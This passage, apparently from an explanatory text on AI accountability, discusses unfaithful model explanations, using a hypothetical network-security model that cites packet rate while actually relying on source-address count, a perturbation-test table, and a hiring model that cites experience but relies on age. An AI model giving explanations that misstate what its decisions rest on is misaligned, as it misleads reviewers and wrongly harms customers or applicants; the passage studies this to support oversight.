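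Suppose the security team wrongly blocks 40 customers in a month, and the model's explanation for each block cites a high packet rate. The reviewer confirms the rates are real and changes the prompt so that only rates above 3,000 count as abnormal. The next month the team wrongly blocks 38 customers, because the model's answers depend mainly on the number of source addresses.

The team could have tested the 40 saved records before changing anything. The results might have looked like this.

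| Change to the saved records | Answers that change from "attack" to "normal" |
|---|---|
| None, run again | 1 of 40 |
| Packet rate made normal | 3 of 40 |
| Source count made normal | 35 of 40 |

The second month's complaints would have exposed the mistake anyway, because blocked customers notice at once, and someone could argue from this that checkable sources are enough. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that the decision was wrong, so there may be no complaints to expose a model that cites work experience but relies on age.

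A faithful explanation isn't enough for accountability either. If the model in the money-laundering example relied on the customer's nationality and said so, its explanation would be faithful, but the bank would still have no acceptable ground for the decision. A customer who contests a decision needs evidence that supports it, while the people who must stop the error from recurring need to know what the model relied on. A reviewer can investigate both if the organisation has kept the prompt, the input, the output and access to the same model version.
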